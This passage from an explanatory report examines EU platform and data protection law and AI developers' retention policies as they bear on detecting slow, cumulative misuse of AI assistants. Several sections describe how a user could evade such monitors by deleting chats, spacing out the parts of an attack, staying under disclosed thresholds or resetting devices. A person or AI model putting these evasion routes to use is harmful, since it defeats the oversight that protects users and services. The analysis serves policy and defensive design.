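The act's preamble describes content as manifestly illegal if a layperson can see that it is illegal without any real analysis. Most of the slow attacks described so far would therefore score zero, because it isn't illegal to report that the Russian defence ministry claims to have captured a village, or to rate a misleading note as helpful. A platform can still act against such conduct under its own terms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks from coordinated manipulation of their services, but that duty doesn't include a rule for when to suspend an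 account. A private chat with an assistant doesn't fit the act's definition of an online platform well, because the definition covers services that spread users' content to the public.

Platform users can challenge a suspension. The platform has to give its reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. They can also go to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. If a platform suspends someone over a pattern of posts and deletes them after 30 days, the person who handles a complaint in month five will have little evidence to review. The platform would need to preserve the evidence when it makes the decision.

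*Platforms, Online Surveillance, and the European Union* argues that the act increases the surveillance capacity of platforms and governments, and endangers free expression and private life. Article 23 is a fairly modest part of this, because it concerns illegal posts that the platform has found or someone has reported, and the act rules out any general duty to monitor. Still, a platform that wants a complete count of a user's illegal posts has a reason to search for them more thoroughly.

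### Data protection rules on scoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the content is lawful. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a risk score attached to an account. A company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, so the company has to justify the one it chooses.

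SCHUFA, a German credit agency, kept records of people's release from their remaining debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a private agency couldn't keep such records longer than the register did. The ruling shows that a company can't keep a record indefinitely just because it might help to predict behaviour, but it doesn't set a limit for chat logs, which don't come from a public register.

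The other case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

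A company that sold abuse scores to AI services could be in the same position as SCHUFA. If its customers closed every account that scored above 0.7, the scoring company would probably have to comply with Article 22 itself. Article 22 applies more directly to a service that computes its own score and acts on it automatically, provided the effect on the user is serious enough. Refusing one answer probably isn't serious enough, but closing an account that someone needs for work might be.

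Article 22 allows automated decisions in some cases, such as when a contract makes them necessary or the person has explicitly agreed. In these two cases, the company must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person makes the decision, but a reviewer who approves every flag doesn't count as making it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes four Uber drivers who contested the closure of their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in such closures was hardly more than symbolic.

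An accused user also needs to know how the score came about. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. In abuse monitoring, however, an attacker can use the same explanation to stay below the threshold. An honest user would benefit most from being told which messages counted and why, while disclosing the exact weights would mainly help an attacker.

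None of these GDPR rules had changed by late November 2026, though the EU was considering amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position.

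Two of the proposed changes would matter for cumulative scores. One concerns people's requests for copies of their data, which may be the only way to find out which messages raised a score. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, employers could refuse a request by arguing that the worker wants evidence for a dispute. The Council's version may be narrower; Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

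The other change would clarify when data labelled with a code instead of a name still count as personal. The same data could be personal for one company but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. This might make it easier for AI companies to compare coded records and catch an attacker who sends each request to a different company. But to act against a user, a recipient would have to match the code to an account, which would make the data personal again.

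### How long AI developers keep conversations

The retention periods below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for consumers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* and OpenAI's developer documentation give the periods for businesses. Covered models are Anthropic's most capable models, which have stricter rules.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | What the company may keep longer |
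|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Flagged chats for up to 2 years and their safety scores for up to 7 |
| Claude covered models for businesses | 30 days by default | Material under safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep |
| OpenAI's service for developers | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, which can include safety scores | Whatever it needs to prevent harm or comply with the law |

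Retention periods for consumer accounts are long enough to detect some very slow attacks, but users control much of the record. An attacker can delete each chat after using it, and Anthropic will erase any text its systems haven't flagged within 30 days of the deletion. Honest users need the same right for ordinary reasons. Users who let Anthropic train on their chats agree to retention for up to five years, but Anthropic keeps that data de-identified for training, not as a history of the account.

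Scores for flagged chats can outlast the text by up to five years. Suppose a detector mistakes a crime writer's dialogue for a real threat in 2026. If Anthropic improves the detector in 2027, it can rescore the dialogue and correct the mistake. By 2029 the text may be gone, but the old score could remain until 2033. A score whose text has been deleted could still be a reason to look more closely at new activity, but it would be a poor reason to close an account.

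Businesses often want a *zero data retention* contract, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) explained that its existing safety checks for these customers judged each interaction alone, which made them single-item checks. Such a check can still cover a whole conversation if the application sends the earlier messages with each new one, as it does with the chat firewall described earlier. But the company can't put together the text of an attack spread over separate conversations, because it hasn't kept them.

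In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its covered models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, and says that espionage campaigns also show up only across many requests. The company expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models.

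The 30-day default still applied in November, so that headline is exaggerated. However, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models for a limited time while it introduced a system that lets customers hold the records themselves.

### Records that the customer holds

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords, and sends any alert to the customer's staff. OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details.

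Both designs let software read a history that the AI company's employees can't. They suit a bank that is worried about a rogue employee or a stolen account, but are less suited to catching a dishonest customer, who holds the evidence and gets the alert. How well they work in that case depends largely on whether the customer can alter or withhold the records without the AI company noticing. An attack spread over several customers could also be hard to detect, because each customer's texts are in a separate store. Neither announcement gives a detection rate.

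The accused may be the company or one of its employees. A company can investigate using its own records and, in OpenAI's design, choose to share them in an appeal. An employee depends on the employer, which holds the records and decides what to do about the alert. In the EU, the employee could request their data from the employer under the GDPR, but the Omnibus could weaken this kind of request, according to the trade union study.

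### Keeping less

A service can also delete each message and keep only its score. A CUSUM or a fading total of those scores can still reveal an attack made of weak signals, but not one made of individually harmless parts.

An accused user could check the arithmetic but couldn't show that a suspicious message was a line from a novel. Even if the user had kept a copy, the service couldn't tell whether it was genuine. The service could fix this by storing a *hash* of each message, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the text, and checking the user's copy against it. This helps only people who keep their messages. The service would also have to mix a secret random value into each hash, or an insider could work out short messages by trying likely ones.

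Keeping flagged cases for two years and deleting everything else after 30 days preserves some text. But as with any time window, an attacker can get past the monitor by spacing out the parts of an attack. The longer retention doesn't help, because no part scores high enough on its own to be flagged.

This policy can also make an honest user look worse. If a crime writer has 900 chats in a year and the detector wrongly flags three, eventually only those three and the last month's chats remain. A reviewer will see a record made up largely of suspicious material. The writer can dispute the text of the three but can't point to the deleted chats about the same novel. Keeping a count of the harmless chats would at least show that the three were 0.3% of the total.

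Some services start keeping text only after they suspect someone. OpenAI reserves the right to do this with a zero-retention customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, after notifying the customer in writing. Text from the earlier parts of an attack can't be recovered. The notice lets an honest customer object or take its sensitive work elsewhere, but it also gives a guilty one a chance to stop.

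*Processing on the device* keeps the history on the user's phone or computer and sends out only an alarm. In 2021 Apple announced a plan of this kind to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud. Each match would produce an encrypted record, and Apple could open the records only once an account had about 30 matches. A person would then check the images before Apple closed the account, and the user could appeal. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. It dropped the plan in 2022, after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

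Apple's plan would have used encryption to enforce a cumulative threshold, but it counted matches against a fixed list. No such list exists for slow attacks, so the phone would have to run a detector and keep a running total. An attacker could study the detector, erase the device to reset the total, or divide the work between two phones. On-device processing is therefore better suited to protecting the phone's owner, for example from a scammer who gains their trust over several weeks, because the owner then has no reason to tamper with the detector. An accused owner would have the full record, but the service would have no independent copy to check it against.

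*Aggregate analysis* looks for patterns across many users without studying any one of them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The software groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has a model describe the rest, so staff read descriptions of groups instead of chats. Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to find a network of accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

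Clio found the network because many accounts were doing much the same thing. It would miss one patient person working alone, because it discards groups that small to protect privacy. The parts of a split-up task could also end up in separate groups, as in other systems that group requests by subject. Because Clio's summaries describe groups rather than individuals, nobody has an accusation to appeal until staff trace a group back to its accounts. Each account holder then needs to know which of their conversations counted, as any other suspect would, but the group's summary doesn't include that information.
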